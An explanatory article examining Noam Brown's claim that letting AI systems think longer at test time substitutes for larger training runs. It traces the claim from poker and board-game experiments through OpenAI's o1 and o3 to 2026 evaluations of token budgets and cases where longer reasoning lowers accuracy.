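# Noam Brown's argument that longer thinking at test time drives AI progress

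## Test-time compute and the poker experiments behind Brown's argument

Noam Brown is a research scientist at OpenAI. According to TEDAI's *Noam Brown*, he created Libratus and Pluribus, the first programs to beat top professionals at no-limit poker, and at Meta he co-developed Cicero, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. At OpenAI he helped create o1, a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers. His work on poker led him to argue that a program improves when its makers use more computation to build it, and also when it uses more computation on each question.

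Training compute is the computation used to make a model. Test-time compute, also called inference compute, is the computation the finished model uses on a single question or task. A developer pays for training once but pays for test-time compute with every question. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token a model writes takes another pass through its network, so a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers uses far more test-time compute than one that replies in ten tokens.

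Charts in this field usually put compute on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies the amount by ten. One reason is that a single experiment can span five powers of ten, and an ordinary axis would crowd the smaller values together near zero. The other is that gains often form a straight line on a logarithmic axis, because each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points to the score. Researchers call this pattern log-linear returns. Scores keep improving as compute grows, but each further gain of the same size takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

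### From Claudico to Libratus

When Brown began his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2012, research groups entered poker programs in an annual competition and won by making them larger. A player can hold about 2.5 billion different hands by the last betting round of Texas hold'em. Programmers could not compute a strategy for each, so they sorted similar hands into "buckets" and treated every hand in a bucket alike. Brown told the podcast No Priors, while he still worked at Meta, that his group went from 5,000 buckets to 30,000 and then 90,000, and that each year's larger bot beat its predecessor. He compares the number of buckets to the number of parameters in a neural network. *Hierarchical Abstraction, Distributed Equilibrium Computation, and Post-Processing*, by Brown, Ganzfried and Sandholm, describes the champion of that period. Its advance also came from scale, since spreading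 the calculation over many more processor cores allowed a finer set of buckets.

In 2015 the Carnegie Mellon group matched their bot Claudico against four top professionals over 80,000 hands, with $120,000 in prize money. Claudico lost by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands, according to Brown's lecture slides *RL for LLMs*. (The big blind is a compulsory opening bet that players use as a unit of winnings.) Brown noticed that the bot, which had trained for two months on about a thousand processors, acted instantly during play, whereas the professionals stopped to think in difficult spots, sometimes for five seconds and sometimes for a minute. After the match he worked out how much the bot would gain from search, which means computing a better strategy for the current situation during the hand. He says in The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn't Make Sense Anymore* that by early 2016 he knew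 what he had to build, and that he spent a year building it.

The result was Libratus, which played four leading specialists in January 2017 over 20 days and 120,000 hands, for a $200,000 prize pool, and won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand (Brown and Sandholm, 2017, *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*). That equals 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, the unit used for Claudico's defeat.

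The two matches do not isolate the effect of search. Libratus also had a new training algorithm, and MIT Technology Review's *Noam Brown* describes a component that reviewed each day's hands in the evening for weaknesses the humans might exploit. The 2017 paper contains the controlled comparison.

### What the search does, and what it gained

Libratus started from a "blueprint", an approximate strategy for the whole game that its makers computed in advance using a simplified version. When a hand reached the third of its four betting rounds, the program computed a new, more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand, without grouping similar cards together. It did this again after every later bet by its opponent.

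Chess programs had searched ahead like this for decades. Hidden cards make it harder, which Brown and Sandholm illustrate with a coin game. Player 1 sees how the coin landed and may sell it, which on average earns her 50 cents for heads and loses her 50 cents for tails. If she keeps it, Player 2 guesses the side, with a dollar at stake. Player 2's best plan is to guess heads a quarter of the time. If the two sale prices are swapped, the best plan is to guess heads three quarters of the time, although the guessing part of the game hasn't changed. A poker program that solves the rest of a hand in isolation misses this dependence, because it ignores what the opponent could have earned by playing differently earlier. Brown and Sandholm fix this by letting the imagined opponent either play on or take a fixed payoff, set from the blueprint to match what she could have expected.

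They scored the methods by exploitability, which Brown's thesis slides define as how much a strategy would lose to a best response, meaning an opponent who knows the strategy and plays perfectly against it. The formula is exp(σ) = u(σ\*) − u(σ, BR(σ)), where u is the player's expected winnings, σ\* is an equilibrium strategy and BR(σ) is the best response to σ. Perfect play scores zero. Full no-limit hold'em has 10^161 decision points, so the experiments used smaller games. Flop hold'em ends after two betting rounds and came in a small and a large version, and turn hold'em ends after three. For each game the researchers computed blueprints with different numbers of buckets, then applied search to each one. The table gives exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per hand for the search variant that combines all their refinements.

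| Game | Buckets | Blueprint alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop hold'em | 200 | 88.7 | 9.6 |
| | 2,000 | 37.4 | 4.9 |
| | 30,000 | 9.1 | 1.7 |
| Large flop hold'em | 200 | 283.7 | 49.1 |
| | 2,000 | 165.2 | 37.2 |
| | 30,000 | 41.4 | 8.8 |
| Turn hold'em | 200 | 684.6 | 113.3 |
| | 2,000 | 465.1 | 83.2 |
| | 20,000 | 345.5 | 70.7 |

In small flop hold'em, search during the hand with the crudest blueprint had an exploitability of 9.6, close to the 9.1 of the finest blueprint without search, which was 150 times larger. In turn hold'em, search with a 200-bucket blueprint did better than the 20,000-bucket blueprint alone, with only a third of its exploitability. A separate test used bet sizes the program had not prepared for. Older programs treated such a bet as if it were one of the sizes they were prepared for, which gave an exploitability of 1,465. Solving the rest of the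 hand again after the bet reduced that to 119.

Whether extra computation helped depended on the search method. The simplest form of search assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far, and in large flop hold'em with 30,000 buckets it raised exploitability from 41.4 to 396.8. Brown credits the algorithm as much as the hardware. Pluribus, his later program for six players, looked only a few moves ahead and cost under $150 to train. He told No Priors that such a result would have been possible 20 years earlier if anyone had known the approach.

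### The 100,000-fold figure

In his best-known statement of the poker result, Brown gives a factor much larger than 150. According to a machine-made outline by TwinMind, he said in a TED talk that 20 seconds of thinking per hand improved the bot as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it for 100,000 times longer, and that he first thought the result was a bug. He gave the same factor on No Priors, where he compared it with the hundredfold increase he had managed in the first three years of his doctorate. That comparison shows that the figure has to be an extrapolation, since nobody had a poker bot 100,000 times larger to play against.

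The 2017 paper that Brown's slides credit for their chart of search in poker contains neither the 20-second figure nor the 100,000 figure. Its blueprints differ in size by a factor of 100 or 150, and it does not vary the length of training. But its results for turn hold'em show how one could arrive at a number like 100,000. In that game, using 100 times as many buckets cut exploitability roughly in half, from 684.6 to 345.5, while adding search to the smallest blueprint cut it to a sixth. If each further hundredfold increase in size also halved exploitability, a blueprint without search would have to be a little under 200,000 times larger to match that result.

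That line cannot stay straight, however. Turn hold'em has about 55 million distinct situations for each sequence of bets, some 276,000 times 200. A blueprint of that size would need no buckets and would have almost nothing left to exploit, so the curve must bend downwards before then, and the true equivalent is probably lower than the straight line suggests. In flop hold'em, the entire unsimplified game is only about 6,400 times larger than the smallest blueprint, so a factor of 100,000 is impossible. The experiments support a replacement value of at least a hundredfold, but the remaining factor of 1,000 lies beyond the data. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown later said that thinking before acting in poker, Diplomacy and the card game Hanabi was equivalent to making the model 1,000 to 100,000 times bigger.

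### The same trade in Go and Hex

Brown draws a parallel with Go. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, combines a neural network that suggests moves and judges positions with a search through possible continuations. Brown's slides compare the full program, which is superhuman, with the same program without search at test time. He told No Priors that the raw network behind AlphaGo plays substantially below top human level, and that matching the full program by training alone would require scaling the network up by 100,000 times, "if you crunch the numbers". The gap between playing with and without search has been observed, but the factor of 100,000 is again a calculation about a network that nobody has trained.

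*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how training compute trades off against test-time compute in a smaller game, Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 programs using AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that learns entirely from games against itself. Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 points of Elo, the rating system that chess players use, until play became perfect. Jones then varied the number of positions each program examined before a move, from 1 to 512. On the 9×9 board, a program trained with ten times more compute could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the test-time compute.

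A small network that can learn perfect play on that board needs about 500,000 operations to evaluate one position. Suppose a developer uses 10^16 operations to train such a network and has it examine 32 positions per move, which takes 1.6 × 10^7 operations. With a tenth of the training, the program would need 15 times the search to play as well, which is 480 positions, or 2.4 × 10^8 operations per move. The developer saves 9 × 10^15 operations in training but uses 2.24 × 10^8 more for every move, so the lightly trained program uses less computation in total until it has made about 40 million moves. Relying on search is therefore more efficient for a few important games, but more training is better for a program that millions of people use every day.

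Jones had expected test-time search to need much less compute than training, and was surprised that one could so easily substitute for the other. Jones's eventual explanation was that search only has to find a good move in one position, while training must prepare the network for every position that might come up.

At Jones's rate, increasing search from 1 position to 512, the full range tested, can replace about a 200-fold increase in training compute. To match the larger claims and save a factor of 100,000, a program would need about 760,000 times as much search, and the curves for individual Hex programs flatten well before that. Go and poker may have better rates. Other researchers found similar returns to training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), which reviews this work, cites only Jones for the trade-off between training and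 search.

### Why language models were a harder case

All these games suit search. Their rules are fixed, so a program can play out a line of moves and know exactly what position results. Each line ends in a win or a loss, so the program can judge whether it was good. Researchers also had a search method for each game, though the methods differed. Brown pointed out on No Priors that the tree search that works in chess and Go fails in poker and Diplomacy. A request for an essay or a business plan has no list of legal moves and no final score.

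This obstacle made Brown doubt that advanced AI was near. Over a meal in late 2021, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, asked him when he expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Brown told Latent Space that he had answered that it was quite far away, because language models had no general way to reason before they responded, and larger training runs would become unaffordable before they made up for the lack. According to TubeGraph's summary of another interview, he thought the research problem would take at least a decade to solve. Sutskever agreed that something beyond larger training runs was missing, but replied that "maybe it's not that hard". The problem took two or three years to solve, and Brown now says he was wrong.

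Brown was still calling it an open question in an interview that Imbue, an AI company, published in February 2023. He said developers kept scaling up training while the computation used for each answer stayed fixed, and the methods from poker and Go were "always relatively domain specific". On the podcast No Priors, he said the leading models had probably cost about $50 million to train and he could imagine two more tenfold increases before the cost became unrealistic, yet an answer cost about a penny. He thought that if someone found a general method, a model might prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, within five years, and that the proof would be worth having even at a million dollars per token. When he joined OpenAI in July 2023, he announced that he would try to make the methods he had used in games truly general.

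## Brown's case for thinking time as a second way to scale AI

OpenAI released an early version of o1 on September 12, 2024, fourteen months after Brown joined. It was the general method he had been looking for. o1 writes a chain of thought, intermediate text for its own use, before it answers. Its answers improve when it writes more. In a post that day, which the reference page *o1* (2024) reproduces, Brown wrote that o1 thought for seconds but that OpenAI wanted later versions to think for hours, days or even weeks.

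### From prompting to reinforcement learning

Researchers already knew ways to use more computation on an answer. In 2022, Wei and colleagues raised models' scores by prompting them to write out their steps. But the models had learned to write such steps mostly by imitating human documents, which rarely include failed attempts.

The other method was majority voting, in which a model answers the same question many times and the most common answer is used. This raised the score of Minerva, Google's mathematical language model, from 33.6% to 50.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Brown notes in his 2026 Stanford slides that the gain flattens before 100 samples.

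For example, suppose a model reaches the right answer in 30% of its attempts, and no single wrong answer turns up in more than 10%. Choosing the most common answer from many attempts will then almost always succeed. But if one particular mistake turns up in 40% of attempts, the same method will almost always fail. As the number of attempts grows, the score levels off at the share of problems where the model's most common answer is right. Each attempt also starts from scratch, so none can correct or build on another.

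o1 does its extra work within one long attempt. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives results on the 2024 AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States. Voting over 64 answers raised GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, from 9.3% to 13.4%. o1 scored 74.4% with a single answer and 83.3% with voting.

OpenAI attributes the difference to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. It did not publish its algorithm, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it trained a comparable model, R1-Zero, which Brown uses as an example in his slides. R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question, and the training algorithm compared each answer's reward r with the average for the group:

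advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the text of the right answers more likely, including the intermediate steps that led to them. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy and response length increased together.

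Soon after the release, Brown described a similar discovery at OpenAI on the Sequoia Capital podcast *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. His colleagues had discussed at length how to make a model notice a mistake, go back and try something else. As a baseline, they let the model think for longer, and it began to do these things without any mechanism designed for them. His colleague Hunter Lightman had doubted he would ever see this in a program that predicts one token after another.

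### The o1 and o3 results

OpenAI's announcement included two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME. One plots accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute the finished model used on the exam. In both, accuracy rises in a roughly straight line on a logarithmic compute axis. The second chart was the new evidence for Brown's argument, because it showed a language model improving with more compute at test time, as he had seen in games. OpenAI put no figures on the compute axes, so outsiders could see the shape of the trend but not how much accuracy a tenfold increase in compute added.

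A successor, o3, followed within months. OpenAI said that it used ten times as much training compute as o1. *How far can reasoning models scale*, from Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, concludes that the tenfold increase almost certainly refers to reinforcement learning. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* reports that o3 scored 88% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 77% for o1. It also reports that o3 reached a rating of 2,727 on the programming site Codeforces, compared with o1's 1,673. At its highest setting, o3 cost about $3,000 for each puzzle in the visual reasoning test ARC-AGI. These were record scores at the time. But o3 had more training than o1 and also thought for longer, so its scores do not show how much each change contributed.

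A straight line on such a chart follows the formula

score = a + b·log₁₀(compute)

where a is the score at one unit of compute and b is the number of points that each tenfold increase adds. Suppose a model scores 40 when it uses a penny's worth of compute per question, and b is 10. To reach 70 it needs three tenfold increases, or 1,000 times as much compute, which brings the cost to $10 per question.

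By the same formula, the model would score 100 at $10,000 per question and 110 at $100,000, but the test ends at 100%, so the line has to bend. Researchers often use an S-shaped logistic curve instead. On this curve, the rate of gain per tenfold increase in spending is proportional to s(100 − s), where s is the current score. If the rate is 10 points at a score of 50, it falls to 3.6 at 90 and 0.4 at 99. A curve may therefore flatten near the top only because the test has few unsolved questions left.

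The line can also flatten at low compute. Epoch AI's *Compute vs accuracy* plots GPQA Diamond scores against training compute. Most models trained with less than 10^24 operations did little better than guessing, while above that level each tenfold increase in compute added about 12 points.

### A penny per question

In his October 2024 TED talk, *AI Won't Plateau*, Brown updated the comparison he had made at Meta between expensive training and answers that cost about a penny. According to the transcript on the language-learning site VoiceTube, he said that GPT-2 cost about $5,000 to train in 2019 and that the leading models of 2024 could cost hundreds of millions. Three more tenfold increases would bring that to hundreds of billions, and he agreed that scaling would break down at some point.

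He then cited the 2021 board-game result, which he rounded to say that ten times more thinking had about the same effect as ten times more training. A developer who wanted a better model could therefore increase spending on training from hundreds of millions of dollars to billions, or increase spending on each query from one cent to ten cents.

As in Hex, whether larger training runs or longer thinking is cheaper depends on the number of queries. If a larger training run costs $3 billion instead of $300 million, the developer pays an extra $2.7 billion once. Longer thinking costs an extra nine cents per query, which reaches the same total after 30 billion queries. A service that answers a billion questions a day would get there in a month, but a laboratory with a thousand hard problems never would. Brown's argument is strongest for rare, valuable questions like the ones he uses as examples.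 He asked the TED audience who would pay more than a dollar for a new cancer treatment, then a thousand dollars, then a million. He then asked about more efficient solar panels and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unproven.

Brown estimated how much test-time compute could grow in a December 2024 episode of the Unsupervised Learning podcast, *OpenAI Researcher Noam Brown Unpacks the Full Release of o1*. According to TubeGraph's summary, he compared the penny that people paid for a ChatGPT query with the millions of dollars they would pay for the solution to an important problem. Going from $0.01 to $1,000,000 is an increase of eight orders of magnitude. He thought test-time compute was where pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, had been at the time of GPT-2.

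The eight orders of magnitude measure how much more people might be willing to spend, not whether answers keep improving over that whole range. A buyer who would pay a million dollars for a drug would pay less for a failed attempt to find one. Part of the range has since come into use, however. Brown's 2026 slides list thinking times of seconds for o1, minutes for o3, hours for the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and days or weeks for that year's scaffolds, which are software that runs a model repeatedly or combines several runs. The schedule he had set out on the day of o1's release took less than two years. Going from ten seconds to a week multiplies the time by about 60,000, nearly five orders of magnitude, although time is only a rough guide to compute.

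### Why the base model matters

Brown told Latent Space in June 2025 that a model needs a certain level of ability before extra thinking helps, so he does not present thinking time as a replacement for pretraining. He said reinforcement learning on GPT-2 would have gained almost nothing, just as a pigeon would not get better at chess by thinking for a thousand years. He thinks this partly explains why reasoning models appeared when they did. He made the same point about GPT-3 on No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), saying that a budget of $10 million would get little more out of it than $10 or even $1. A 2026 model, by contrast, does much more with $10,000 than with $10.

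Pretraining gives a model its first guess about which ideas are worth trying. In his interview with The Transcript Desk, Brown compared search without this guidance to a million monkeys at typewriters, who would take a very long time to find something useful. He recalled that from about 2017 to 2021, reinforcement learning researchers tried to do without human data, which worked in Go but not in the video game StarCraft. He considers the evidence for pretraining on internet text very strong.

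Data from many models support him. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) groups models by training compute and compares their scores at different token budgets. The groups with more training scored higher at every budget. The paper also makes a cleaner comparison between two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, the larger of which had about nine times as much training compute. The larger model scored higher on every test, and on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as many points from each additional token. On tau2-bench, which tests how well a model deals with customers and uses tools, the smaller model gained more per token. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that larger models benefit most from extra thinking on hard tasks, while small models have more to gain on easier ones.

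Within these limits, one kind of compute can still replace the other. The less trained models needed 1.6 million tokens to match the GPQA Diamond score that models with ten times their training compute reached with 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the token counts give a factor of about 14. That is close to the factor of 15 in Hex, though a token from a smaller model usually takes less computation.

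### Answers that nobody can easily check

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt. In mathematics a program can compare the final answer with the known one, and in programming it can run tests. Critics concluded that reasoning models would improve only in such fields.

Brown's account of reasoning partly supports the objection. He told Sequoia Capital that thinking helps most when a solution is hard to find but easy to recognize. Someone solving a Sudoku puzzle, for example, can try many possibilities and will know when one is right. But someone who does not know the capital of Bhutan would gain nothing from thinking about it for two years. He thought this helped explain why o1 was strongest in science and mathematics.

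But Brown rejects the idea that reasoning is useful only for tasks with easily checked rewards. On Latent Space, he gave the counterexample of Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes reports. No simple test can tell whether a report is good, yet the models write them very well and many people use the product. Brown called this an "existence proof" that reasoning models can succeed without such rewards.

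The Deep Research example refutes the claim that such success is impossible, but it does not show how much of the product's quality comes from longer thinking, because the product can also look things up. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* provides broader evidence, comparing reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts across Epoch AI's collection of benchmarks. Reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks and gained more than five percentage points on most of the others. However, the collection favors reasoning models because benchmarks tend to have answers that are easy to check. Epoch AI expects the benefits to spread but to remain largest in fields like mathematics and programming.

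### A factor of 10 or a factor of 100,000

The same study directly tests Brown's comparison with training. It estimates the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase an ordinary model's training compute to match a reasoning model. Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and training compute of OpenAI's GPT models and used it to estimate how much pretraining compute an ordinary model would need to reach o1's score. It then divided that figure by the training compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. The result was about 9 on GPQA Diamond. Across three science and mathematics tests, with Anthropic's Claude models included, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10.

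This is a large gain from one change in method, and Epoch AI thinks it plausibly exceeds the gain from the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models. It is also 10,000 times smaller than the factor of 100,000 that Brown gives for poker. Much of the gap comes from how the calculation works. If a new method adds Δ points, and each tenfold increase in training adds b points, then

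compute-equivalent gain = 10^(Δ/b)

The slope b is in the exponent, so the result depends heavily on how fast training alone improves the score. In turn hold'em, a hundredfold larger strategy only halved the bot's weaknesses. When training helps this slowly, matching a sizeable gain from search takes an enormous increase in training. Language models improve much faster with training, so matching a similar gain takes a smaller increase.

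The estimate for o1 is sensitive to the slope. By OpenAI's figures, o1 beat GPT-4o by 27 points on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI found a slope of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute across many developers' models. At that rate, o1's gain would be equivalent to using about 170 times as much compute. An estimate of 9 times requires a slope of about 28 points. The slope may be steeper partly because OpenAI's later GPT models had better training methods as well as more compute, and the slope reflects both. Epoch AI warns that its approach could understate the gain from reasoning for this reason.

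The amount of extra thinking also differed. Brown's poker bot went from about 10 milliseconds per decision to 20 seconds per hand, an increase of up to 2,000-fold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens with its thinking mode on as with it off. Epoch AI attributes roughly half of the Claude gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the thinking mode and the other half to reinforcement learning. If the whole gain is a factor of 10, each half is a factor of about 3. On that estimate, 10 to 20 times more thinking helped about as much as three times more training, well below the one-for-one rate in Brown's TED talk.

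## Do results keep improving as models think longer?

Brown's claims about the models of 2026 cover far larger increases in thinking than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's factor of 10 to 20. His June 2026 essay, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, argues that performance increasingly depends on test-time compute, so a single benchmark score doesn't show what a model can do. He also gave a talk on the essay at ICML, a machine learning conference.

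Brown's argument depends on the plateau, the budget beyond which more thinking no longer raises the score. Brown told No Priors that GPT-3 could not think productively for long, so testers could run it until it stopped improving. GPT-5.5, in a reasonable scaffold, can keep improving for weeks on some benchmarks, longer than testers can wait.

Brown wrote the essay after people reacted skeptically to GPT-5.5. In OpenAI's table of results, it scored only a few percentage points above GPT-5.4 on some benchmarks. But GPT-5.4 thought for much longer at maximum settings, and Brown says GPT-5.5 is far ahead when both have the same thinking time. Suppose both models gain 10 points from each tenfold increase in tokens, and GPT-5.4 scores 70 with a million tokens while GPT-5.5 scores 72 with 100,000. A table of top scores would show a gap of 2 points, but with 100,000 tokens GPT-5.4 would score only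 60, and the gap would be 12.

### Results at millions of tokens

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, provides evidence from outside OpenAI. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, its researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per task. When a run grew too long for the model to process at once, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers, but the run ended early if it kept repeating the same one. In half of the runs, the software showed the model each answer's score.

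The table shows how much the average score rose from the largest budget used in other published tests to the largest budget in the study.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
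| FrontierMath | Expert mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points means that the average model solved one or two more.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a post about the same research, makes the software results look much stronger. It reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens, but doesn't say whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. The paper's numbers suggest a relative increase. The post also reports a gain of about 22% for mathematics and academic tasks, but the average gain on Humanity's Last Exam was only 11.9 points, even from a much lower starting budget. On FrontierMath, the score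 rose 11.7 points to 62.5, a relative gain of 23%. If the software figure is also relative, the average software score rose by roughly 13 points, from about 53 to 66.

The post starts at one million tokens, near the bottom of the usual range for software benchmarks, while the table starts at the top of that range. Most of the improvement on software therefore comes before 7 million tokens on TerminalBench and 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro.

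To decide whether a model had reached its plateau, McFadyen and colleagues measured the rate of gain at the largest budget:

g = [y(B) − y(B/2)] / log₁₀2

Here B is the largest budget and y is the score, so g is how many points a tenfold increase in budget would add at the current rate. They count a curve as flat when g is below 1. All six models still had a g above 1 on TerminalBench, as did all ten models that AISI tested on a set of cybersecurity tasks with up to 50 million tokens. This supports Brown, but the standard is lenient, since a model passes if it gains a third of a point when its budget doubles.

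The scoring also favors long runs because a task counts as solved if any of the model's submissions is correct, even if the model later submits a different answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, models told whether each answer was right gained 15.5 points, compared with 8.3 for models without that feedback, but a new research question has no answer key to provide it.

### Why longer tasks need larger budgets

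In AISI's cybersecurity tasks, a model must break into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. About 8% of the tasks (roughly six) went unsolved until the budget reached 10 million tokens. A longer exercise called The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

AISI summarizes results on the shorter tasks as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models, raising the token budget 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million, lengthened the horizon about sevenfold, from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the larger budget, so progress appeared faster with it. Among models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens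 than at 2.5 million. For example, if a horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a 60% steeper trend would make it double about every 2.9 months.

Longer tasks need larger budgets partly because they contain more work. An agent has to read more files, run more commands and recover from more mistakes. For each of 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, AISI took the cheapest successful run by any model and compared its token count with the time a skilled person would need. The relationship was roughly

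tokens needed ∝ (human time)^k, with k between 0.7 and 1.0

If k is 1, a task that is twice as long needs twice as many tokens. If k is 0.7, it needs about 1.6 times as many. AISI also gives round figures: thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. These figures rise faster than the formula does, even with k at 1. The hour-long task would then need 60 times as many tokens as the minute-long one, but the round figures put the increase at about 1,000 times.

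Under a fixed token budget, the longest tasks run out of tokens first. The score on a benchmark that mixes short and long tasks can therefore rise smoothly as the budget grows, even if each task needs a minimum number of tokens and gains nothing from more.

The AISI curves are imperfect evidence for Brown's argument because they combine two reasons for rising compute. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates the two. Models may be completing larger tasks, or they may be using more compute relative to what a person would cost on the same task. In Brown's poker experiments, the bot thought longer about the same decision, whereas an agent that uses 30 million tokens to attack a network is largely carrying out more steps. The curves therefore show that a small budget understates what a model can do, but not how much better it gets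 by thinking longer about one decision.

### Tasks on which longer thinking does not help

Brown says the benefit of longer thinking depends on the task. On No Priors, he again contrasted recalling a fact with solving a Sudoku. A little thinking helps a model recall a date, but a week of it adds nothing more, whereas a program that keeps trying random numbers will eventually solve any Sudoku. He places all benchmarks somewhere between the two.

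The Sudoku example shows that a task can be infeasible even if scores on it never plateau. A puzzle with 50 empty squares has 9^50 possible fillings, or about 5 × 10^47. Random guessing would eventually find the right one, but not with any realistic amount of compute. Longer thinking is therefore practical only if the score rises fast enough, which depends on how well the model chooses what to try.

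Brown also found that more thinking time did not help GPT-5.5 invent a better algorithm in his own field, although the model did make the algorithms from his doctorate run about a thousand times faster. In June 2026, he thought models still lacked the judgment to pick promising research directions, though they were improving with each release.

HealthBench is AISI's clearest case of a plateau. All six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. In nearly every run the model kept submitting much the same answer until the software stopped it, so most of the budget went unused. But when McFadyen and colleagues split the same budget among ten separate attempts, the share of conversations with at least one answer above a set standard rose from 50% to 78%. A user would still need some way to recognize the best of the ten. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can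 check its own work, for example by running code, and little when feedback is weak.

Ruiloba Portilla presents broader evidence against unlimited gains. Among models released in each half-year, average scores leveled off at some token budget, and the runs with the most tokens usually did not have the highest scores. The budget at which scores leveled off grew over time on most benchmarks. But the analysis mostly compares different models that happened to use different numbers of tokens. A weak model that uses many tokens can make average scores level off even if each model would have improved with more thinking. AISI's method of following the same models across budgets is therefore a better test of Brown's claim.

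AISI also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. This figure compares models rather than measuring the effect of longer thinking, but it means an older model can be the better choice for some tasks even when the newer model's average curve is higher.

In some cases longer thinking lowers accuracy. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks to find such cases. In one task, the prompt describes having an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probability or pieces of computer code, and then asks for the number of fruits, which is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect with little or no reasoning. With longer reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% on prompts with the probability statements, and to about 80% on prompts with code. The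 models' reasoning often included the simple answer but then returned to the distracting details.

In a second version of the experiment, Gema and colleagues did not set how long each model thought. They collected five responses to every question and compared the shortest with the longest. On questions with five distractors, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1 fell from 70% for the shortest responses to 30% for the longest. This comparison can't show that longer thinking caused the errors, because a response that has already gone wrong may run longer. The drop in Claude Opus 4's accuracy is stronger evidence, since it also appeared when the researchers set the thinking budget.

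These failures seem to depend on the task and the training. Accuracy held up on standard arithmetic tests, and a few worked examples largely corrected the errors in another task, predicting students' grades. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), longer reasoning at first made an audio model's accuracy collapse. After training that rewarded the quality of the reasoning as well as the answer, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. When the training also penalized wasteful thinking, accuracy peaked at 77.1% with only 35 to 40 tokens.

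Newer models still sometimes abandon a good answer. When McFadyen and colleagues scored the first or last submission instead of the best one, results fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models reached a correct answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Results did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept correct answers once they found them.

### Gains beyond the budget used in training

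Where the plateau falls may depend on how the developer trained the model. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, notes that reinforcement learning gives a model experience with attempts up to some length. If the longest attempts in training used 100,000 tokens, one kind of model stops improving when it thinks for longer than that, while another keeps improving at a million tokens or more. Tillman calls this ability to improve beyond the training length compute extrapolation.

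A few unusually long training attempts would make the maximum misleading, so Tillman uses a different boundary, N. Tasks that individually use more than N account for at most 1% of training compute. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which test-time gains end. The slope, p, compares the actual score at a larger budget x with the score that the earlier trend, f, would predict:

actual score = f(N) + p·[f(x) − f(N)]

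A slope of 1 means the earlier trend continues unchanged, and a slope of 0 means a plateau. If the trend gives 60 at N and predicts 70 at ten times N, a model that reaches 65 has a slope of 0.5 because it made half the predicted gain.

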